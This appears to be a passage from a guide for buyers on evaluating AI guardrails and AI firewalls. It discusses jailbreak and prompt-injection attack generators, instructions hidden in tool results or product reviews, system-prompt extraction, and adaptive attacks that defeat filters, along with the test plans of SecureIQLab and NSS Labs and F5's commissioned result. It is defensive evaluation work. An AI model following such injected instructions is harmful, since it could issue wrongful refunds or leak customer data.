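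Tech Trenches describes an earlier evaluation of Jev whose results are hard to interpret because it had no baseline. An engineer ran Jev on 1,105 cases from InjecAgent, the set of instructions hidden in tool results. Jev was at least 90% confident in 41.1% of the cases and right in all of those. But Fomin's copy of InjecAgent contained only attacks. If nearly all of the engineer's cases were also attacks, a program that always answered "attack" would do about as well. In another test, splitting one vague question into several precise ones cut false positives on 130 computer commands from 14.5% to 1.8%. Tech Trenches points out that the engineer didn't try the same procedure with an ordinary classifier or language model, so the improvement may have come from the better questions rather than from Jev.

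*Classifying Emails with Jev and the OpenAI Decisions API*, by the email-security company Abnormal, includes proper baselines, but it covers phishing emails rather than attacks on language models. Abnormal tested 40 models on 1,985 synthetic emails. The large general models had the best overall scores but cost much more. When Abnormal required 99% of alarms to be real, most of the models caught only a small fraction of the attacks. OpenAI's decision service caught most of what the best general model caught, and it cost much less and responded much faster. Guardrail rankings will probably change in the same way when buyers demand few false alarms.

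### When specialisation wins

A specialised guard is the better choice when the task is stable, the traffic is heavy and customers are waiting. For the shop's incoming messages, a guard that answers in a fifth of a second and catches as much as a large model is a strong choice. A specialised guard also suits a company that can't send its customers' messages to another provider, since it can run on the company's own hardware.

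A general judge is worth its extra delay when the filter has to interpret disguised requests, or when the policy changes often, because rewriting an instruction is quicker than retraining a guard. It also suits rare checks where a mistake would be serious. The shop could run a one-second check before each refund, though not necessarily on every message.

The shop could also use both, with a fast guard checking everything and a general judge reviewing only what the guard flags. This should produce fewer false positives than the guard alone, but it will miss every attack that either filter allows. Combined this way, Lakera Guard and GPT-5.2 would have caught between 85.8% and 90.5% of the jailbreaks in BELLS-O, depending on how much their misses overlapped. They would have blocked at most 15.9% of the disguised harmless prompts, compared with 81.9% for Lakera Guard alone.

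### Tailored and stock attack generators

A comparison of two attack generators should measure only the difference between them, so both need the same target, goals, feedback, budget and definition of success. They also need the same amount of tuning, which the SQL injection generators in Karakoc and Yilmaz's comparison did not get.

The budget should include preparation. DARWIN-Attack built up its strategies by trying candidates on a practice model, and its limit of 60 queries per request doesn't include that work. The tester should report preparation separately from the work each attack takes, because a real attacker would prepare only once and could then reuse the strategies.

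The size of the gap depends on the target. DARWIN-Attack's lead over the best stock program was 42 points on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only 16.5 points on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, where the stock program already did well. A filter that fails against a stock generator is weak. If the filter holds, the team testing it still needs a tailored attack to judge how it would perform against a determined attacker.

### From a relative rate to a risk

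"Attacks on the tailored model are 4.5 times as likely to succeed" sounds alarming, but the ratio leaves out how often people attack the assistant and what a successful attack costs. A rough estimate of the expected loss needs all three numbers:

expected loss = number of attacks × success rate × average damage

Suppose the shop uses the tailored model from the earlier example in a staff tool that receives 10 attacks a month, and each successful attack costs £200. The expected loss is 10 × 9% × £200, or £180 a month. The base model answers customers on the public website, which receives 1,000 attacks a month, and each successful attack costs £40. Its expected loss is 1,000 × 2% × £40, or £800 a month, which is higher even though a smaller share of the attacks succeed.

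Customisation often changes how much damage an attack can do, as well as how often it succeeds. The base model may have no tools, while a shop's customised model can issue refunds and read order records. A test that compares only their answers to harmful questions will miss the most serious difference between them. The tester should give both models the same tools in a test copy of the application, then count wrongful refunds and leaked addresses separately from rude or embarrassing replies.

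The baseline should be a model the shop could use. If the only baseline is an old model that fails on every request, almost any tailored model will look like an improvement. The most useful baseline is usually the current version of the shop's own assistant, because the decision is whether to replace it.

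## Reading independent and commissioned product tests

Few companies have the staff to run all the tests in the previous sections, so many buyers rely on published ones. A laboratory may run a test on its own initiative, or a vendor may hire it to test one product. In March 2026, SecureIQLab, a security-testing company in Austin, Texas, was preparing an independent comparison of up to 20 AI firewalls and guardrails, and had just tested AI Guardrails for its vendor, F5.

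### SecureIQLab's 32 scenarios

SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) is the plan for the comparison. It has 24 scenarios in which a product should stop an attack, a leak or a faulty answer, and eight in which it should let a harmless request through.

| Part of the test | Scenarios | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 8 | direct and indirect injection, disguised attacks, card numbers in prompts, floods of requests |
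| Output | 13 | leaks of customer data, extraction of the system prompt, harmful SQL or scripts from the model, invented citations |
| Retrieval | 3 | documents with hidden instructions or false information, weaknesses in the document database |
| False positives | 8 | security training material, quoted malicious text, order numbers that look like passwords, long documents, mixed scripts |

Only five of the 24 attack scenarios have prompt injection in their titles. SecureIQLab intends to weight the scenarios by risk, but the plan doesn't give the weights. If all 24 counted equally, a product could fail those five, pass the rest, and score 79%. A buyer mainly worried about injection would learn more from the scores for those five than from the overall score.

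Two of the output scenarios depend partly on how well the developer wrote the application. In one, SecureIQLab checks whether the application encodes HTML from the model so that a browser won't run it. In the other, it checks whether the application parameterises SQL queries that the model writes. Parameterising doesn't help if the model writes a harmful query, as the earlier example of a customer asking for a table of users showed.

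All eight false-positive scenarios use harmless requests that resemble attacks or contain something a filter might mistake for a risk. They help find weaknesses but, judging by Shire and Kim's results, will overstate how many ordinary customers a product would block. In one scenario, SecureIQLab sends 16-digit numbers that are not card numbers and expects products to check both the context and the card checksum. The checksum alone is not enough, because about one in ten random 16-digit numbers passes it.

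The 18 products under consideration include Lakera, Google's Model Armor, and products from F5, Akamai and Cloudflare. In the test application, each product sits between the application's server and the model, so it can inspect both the assembled prompt and the reply. Cloudflare's product scans only incoming requests, so it would be unlikely to do well in the output scenarios. SecureIQLab lets vendors declare in advance which areas they will take part in, and promises to disclose the areas they skip. Two products' total scores could therefore cover different scenarios.

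### Default settings, separate environments and disputes

SecureIQLab installs each product with the settings its vendor recommends, turns on all the relevant protections that are generally available, and adds no tuning. It discloses any exceptions. Vendors can comment on the configuration before the main test, which SecureIQLab scheduled for 18 May. These configuration rules prevent vendors from supplying special settings for the test, but they don't equalize false-positive rates, because some vendors choose more sensitive defaults than others.

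Each product gets its own test environment so that it can't learn from attacks on another product. SecureIQLab plants canary values, which are invented secrets, in the application's documents. If one appears in a reply, the tester knows the application leaked it without needing a judge to decide.

After the test, vendors have two weeks to dispute their results with evidence. SecureIQLab retests a product if it confirms a configuration error, and applies any scoring change to every vendor. This protects vendors from the lab's setup mistakes, but they have no reason to report errors that raised their scores, so corrections will tend to push scores up. A good report would list the scores that changed after a dispute.

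Until the dispute period ends, vendors can also ask to withdraw, even after seeing their preliminary results. SecureIQLab accepts only three grounds: the product is outside the test's scope, it is not yet generally available, or publication would not serve the public interest. If it accepts a request after testing a product, the report will list that product as "Tested, not published". That label is worth looking for, since the missing results may be poor.

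SecureIQLab is less clear about what kind of attacker the products will face. Its test plan describes predefined attacks run with scripts and manual attacks by people, but its announcement of the testing platform (SecureIQLab, 2026) describes AI agents that create and adapt scenarios in real time and learn from each engagement. If the agents adapt to each product, the products will face different attacks, and a product tested later may face more effective ones. The comparison would then be fair only if the agents had the same goals, feedback and number of attempts against every product, and the plan doesn't specify these.

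### How different products can all score 75%

SecureIQLab gives credit both for blocking an attack and for logging it.

| What the product does | Score |
|---|---|
| Blocks and logs the attack | 100% |
| Blocks it without logging it | 75% |
| Logs it but lets it through | 25% |
| Does neither | 0% |

If *B* is the share of attacks that a product blocks and *L* is the share that it logs, and all attacks have equal weight, these values give:

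score = 0.75*B* + 0.25*L*

Suppose three products each face 300 attacks.

| Product | Blocked and logged | Only blocked | Only logged | Neither | Attacks let through | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 75% |
| B | 200 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 75% |
| C | 225 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 75 | 75% |

Product A stops every attack but records none of them, while Product B stops two thirds and records them all. The lamp shop would be much safer with A because it can't recover a refund once it's paid, yet both products get the same score.

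Logging is worth rewarding. SecureIQLab's *Up to 20 AI Firewall Vendors Face First Independent Security Validation* (2026) argues that if a product blocks attacks without logging them, security staff can't investigate them or connect them with other activity. The shop would also need a log to ban someone after 20 suspicious reviews. But a buyer needs to know the share of attacks blocked and the share logged separately, because a score of 90% could come from a product that blocks every attack and logs 60% of them, or from one that logs every attack and blocks only 87%.

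The formula applies only to attacks, so a product that blocked and logged every request, harmless or not, would score 100% on all 24 attack scenarios. Such a product would do badly on the false-positive scenarios, but the plan doesn't explain how those affect the total score. SecureIQLab also runs each test case several times, but the plan doesn't explain how the lab grades an attack that a product blocks in only some runs.

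### The results SecureIQLab has published

SecureIQLab planned to publish the comparison on 20 July 2026. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body that sets rules for product tests, gives the same date in its *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026). SecureIQLab's March announcement instead gave the Black Hat security conference in August as the target. Web searches up to early October 2026 found no published results from the comparison, so a buyer who sees a SecureIQLab score in an advertisement for an AI firewall should check which test it comes from.

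SecureIQLab tested 12 web application and API protection (WAAP) products, a category that includes WAFs. It sent each product 1,608 attacks and 1,487 harmless requests. This was its first WAAP test to include attacks on language models. Nine of the 12 products scored 100% against prompt injection, and the lowest score was 35%.

This result can identify a weak product but can't rank the nine at the top. They may all be very good, or the attacks may have been too easy. Adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues beat every filter they were tried against, so a perfect score in this test is no reason to expect a product to withstand a persistent attacker. SecureIQLab's announcement doesn't give the number of injections, and only 35 of the harmless requests were for language-model applications. If a product flagged none of those 35, its false-positive rate for similar requests could still be as high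 as about 9%.

The test is more informative about ordinary web traffic. SecureIQLab sent 1,452 harmless requests of this kind. Four products flagged none of them, the median product flagged nine (0.6%), and the worst flagged 275 (18.9%). SecureIQLab also reports each product's precision, but a buyer can't apply that figure to live traffic. Even if the worst product caught every attack, its precision would be about 85% in this test and 0.5% on traffic where one request in a thousand was an attack.

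Averages can also be unhelpful. One category covers attacks that exploit an API flaw to open other people's records, the same kind of flaw that exposed customers' addresses in the order-number case. Six products scored 100% and four scored zero, so the average of 58.3% is a poor guide to any one product's performance. The average total score rose from 74.51% in the previous test to 86.80%, but this doesn't show that products improved, because SecureIQLab changed the test and the vendors were different.

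SecureIQLab ranks the 12 products in four tiers, and F5 advertises that it is in the top tier, Leader. The scores that determine these tiers leave out the attacks on language models, so a product could let through most prompt injections and still be a Leader.

### NSS Labs' test plan

NSS Labs, another testing company in Austin, announced a test plan for "AI protection systems" in April 2026. NSS Labs uses this term for products outside the model, application or agent that enforce policies and monitor interactions, so it covers both guardrails and AI firewalls. The announcement, which CIO Influence reprinted, lists eight areas:

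- resistance to prompt injection
- prevention of data theft
- resilience of the system
- accuracy of policy enforcement
- security of agents and their tool calls
- logging and auditing
- speed and capacity
- integration with different models

Agents get more attention here than in SecureIQLab's comparison, which has one scenario for unsafe tool use and excludes products built only to protect agents. The final area could be useful because many more attacks may succeed when the same filter protects a weaker model. But "integration" may only mean that the product has to work with several models, in which case the results wouldn't measure that difference.

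NSS Labs changed its test plan during the spring, so any report that uses the plan should state the version. In March, NSS Labs (2026) described seven areas and hundreds of thousands of attack scenarios. It released another version in April and accepted comments until 15 May. In late July, the posts on its website included results for a network-security service from Zscaler, but apparently none for AI protection systems.

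When results appear, buyers should ask how much of the test the vendors saw in advance. Vendors need to know the general rules, but those who also have the test cases can train their products on them. Buyers should also ask whether NSS Labs tested every product in all eight areas or tested each one only on its documented features. If the lab tests only documented features, a product whose vendor makes no claims about tool calls could miss attacks on them without lowering its score.

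### Who pays for an independent test

SecureIQLab describes its comparison as independently funded and says that vendors' participation does not influence the scores. But vendors can buy the right to use the results in their marketing, and SecureIQLab's *Bridging the Security Intelligence Gap* says that they display its badges in their advertising. A vendor with a poor result is unlikely to pay for this, so SecureIQLab can probably sell more marketing rights when products do well. That gives buyers a good reason to want enough detail to repeat part of the test, though it is not evidence that SecureIQLab inflates scores. The plan describes only the aim of most scenarios and tells readers to contact SecureIQLab for details.

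AMTSO compliance addresses some of these concerns. To comply, SecureIQLab must announce the test publicly, treat the products equally, and disclose its funding and any important conflicts of interest. But AMTSO doesn't design the attacks, and SecureIQLab takes sole responsibility for the plan's content, so compliance doesn't guarantee that the test is difficult. David Ellis signed the plan for SecureIQLab and, according to AMTSO (2025), also sat on AMTSO's board.

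F5 is a customer of SecureIQLab and may also be included in its comparison. SecureIQLab states that it has no known conflicts of interest in selecting vendors. Buyers would still benefit from a list of the vendors in the comparison that have paid SecureIQLab for other work.

NSS Labs also has ties to the industry. Keysight Technologies, which sells testing equipment, is the lead partner in its AI testing programme. F5 announced that it had contributed to an NSS Labs paper on how to test guardrails, along with AWS and Microsoft. All three companies sell guardrails. Their experience could make a test more realistic, but they could also steer it towards attacks their own products handle well.

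### The F5 report

On its page about the commissioned test, F5 writes that it "engaged" SecureIQLab. This presumably means F5 paid, though the page gives no fee. F5 adds that it had no part in designing or running the test.

According to F5, AI Guardrails blocked 19,356 of 19,679 attacks, or 98.36%. F5's public pages give scores for six of the test's ten categories.

| Category | Attacks blocked |
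|---|---|
| Toxic output | 99.72% |
| Harmful content and bias | 99.67% |
| Prompt injection | 99.33% |
| Leaks of sensitive data | 99.01% |
| Excessive agency (an agent exceeding its permissions) | 98.68% |
| Unsafe output | 95.7% |
| Four other categories | no public score |
| All ten categories | 98.36% |

F5 doesn't give the sizes of the ten categories. If they were all the same size, the four without a public score would average about 97.9%, slightly below the overall score. But the guardrail missed 323 attacks in total, so if the sizes differ, it could have missed every attack in a category of 200.

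The prompt-injection score also seems to cover only direct injection. F5's announcement calls the category "prompt injection", but its page about the test gives what appears to be the same score for "direct prompt injection". Indirect injection may be among the four categories without a public score, or the test may not have included it. This matters more to the lamp shop than the difference between 98% and 99%, because the shop's main danger is an instruction hidden in a review.

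F5's score is the share of attacks that the guardrail blocked, so it can't be compared with scores from SecureIQLab's planned comparison, which will also count logging. Under that scoring, with equal weights, the same blocking would earn 73.8% if the guardrail logged nothing and 98.8% if it logged every attack.

The result may be less precise than the number of attacks suggests, because F5 doesn't say how many of the 19,679 were distinct. If all of them were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from 98.2% to 98.5%. If the set instead contained 20 versions of each distinct attack, with a correlation of 0.5 between the versions' results, the test would give about as much information as 1,900 independent attacks. The interval would then run from 97.8% to 98.9%, about three times as wide.

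### Questions to ask about any report

The table applies a checklist to F5's public pages. F5 offers the full *AI Guardrails Security Efficacy Validation Report* to people who fill in a form, and the report may contain answers to some of the open questions.

| Question | What a useful answer includes | F5's public pages |
|---|---|---|
| Who funded the test, and who chose what to publish? | the payer, other business between the lab and the vendor, and all the results | F5 engaged the lab and gives six of ten category scores |
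| Which version and configuration did the lab test? | the test date, product version, settings, and where the filter inspected text | only that the guardrail checked requests before they reached the model and outputs before delivery |
| Who was the attacker? | goals, knowledge, feedback and number of attempts | the number of attacks, but nothing about attempts per goal or attacks revised after a block |
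| What was the operating point? | the threshold, and the false-positive rate on a described set of harmless texts | neither for the guardrail |
| How uncertain is the result? | a confidence interval, and the number of distinct attacks in each category | only the total number of attacks |
| What counted as success? | whether the filter had to flag the attack, block it or prevent actual harm | a blocked attack |
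| What is the result compared with? | the same attacks without the filter, or with a competing product | no comparison for this test |

The missing false-positive rate is the most serious gap. F5's *Evaluating enterprise AI security*, a guide for buyers, recommends that vendors disclose their test methods, the limits of their coverage and the false positives that come with their detection rates. F5's public pages are incomplete by that standard. F5 has published a false-positive figure from its other SecureIQLab test, in which adding the guardrail raised a score from 19% to 97%, but that figure is for the firewall.

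Nothing on the public pages indicates that the test let attackers revise their attempts. At a miss rate of 1.64%, an attacker making 50 independent attempts would have a 56% chance of getting at least one past the guardrail. Real attempts are seldom independent, so to estimate the real risk, readers would need F5 to publish the share of goals an adaptive attacker reached after 1, 10 and 100 attempts.

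Without a run with the guardrail off, a buyer also can't tell how many of the 19,356 blocked attacks would have succeeded.

Many vendors could answer these questions better. Five days before the 98.36% score was announced, F5 complained in *Setting the standard* (2026) that the industry had no widely accepted, rigorous standards for testing AI security products. Until such standards exist, a buyer can put the checklist in the purchase contract and ask for the answers before paying. The most important request is for permission to run the buyer's own harmless messages through the product at the settings used in the vendor's test. The shop could run its 2,000 ordinary messages in an afternoon and compare the resulting false-positive rate with the vendor's detection rate.
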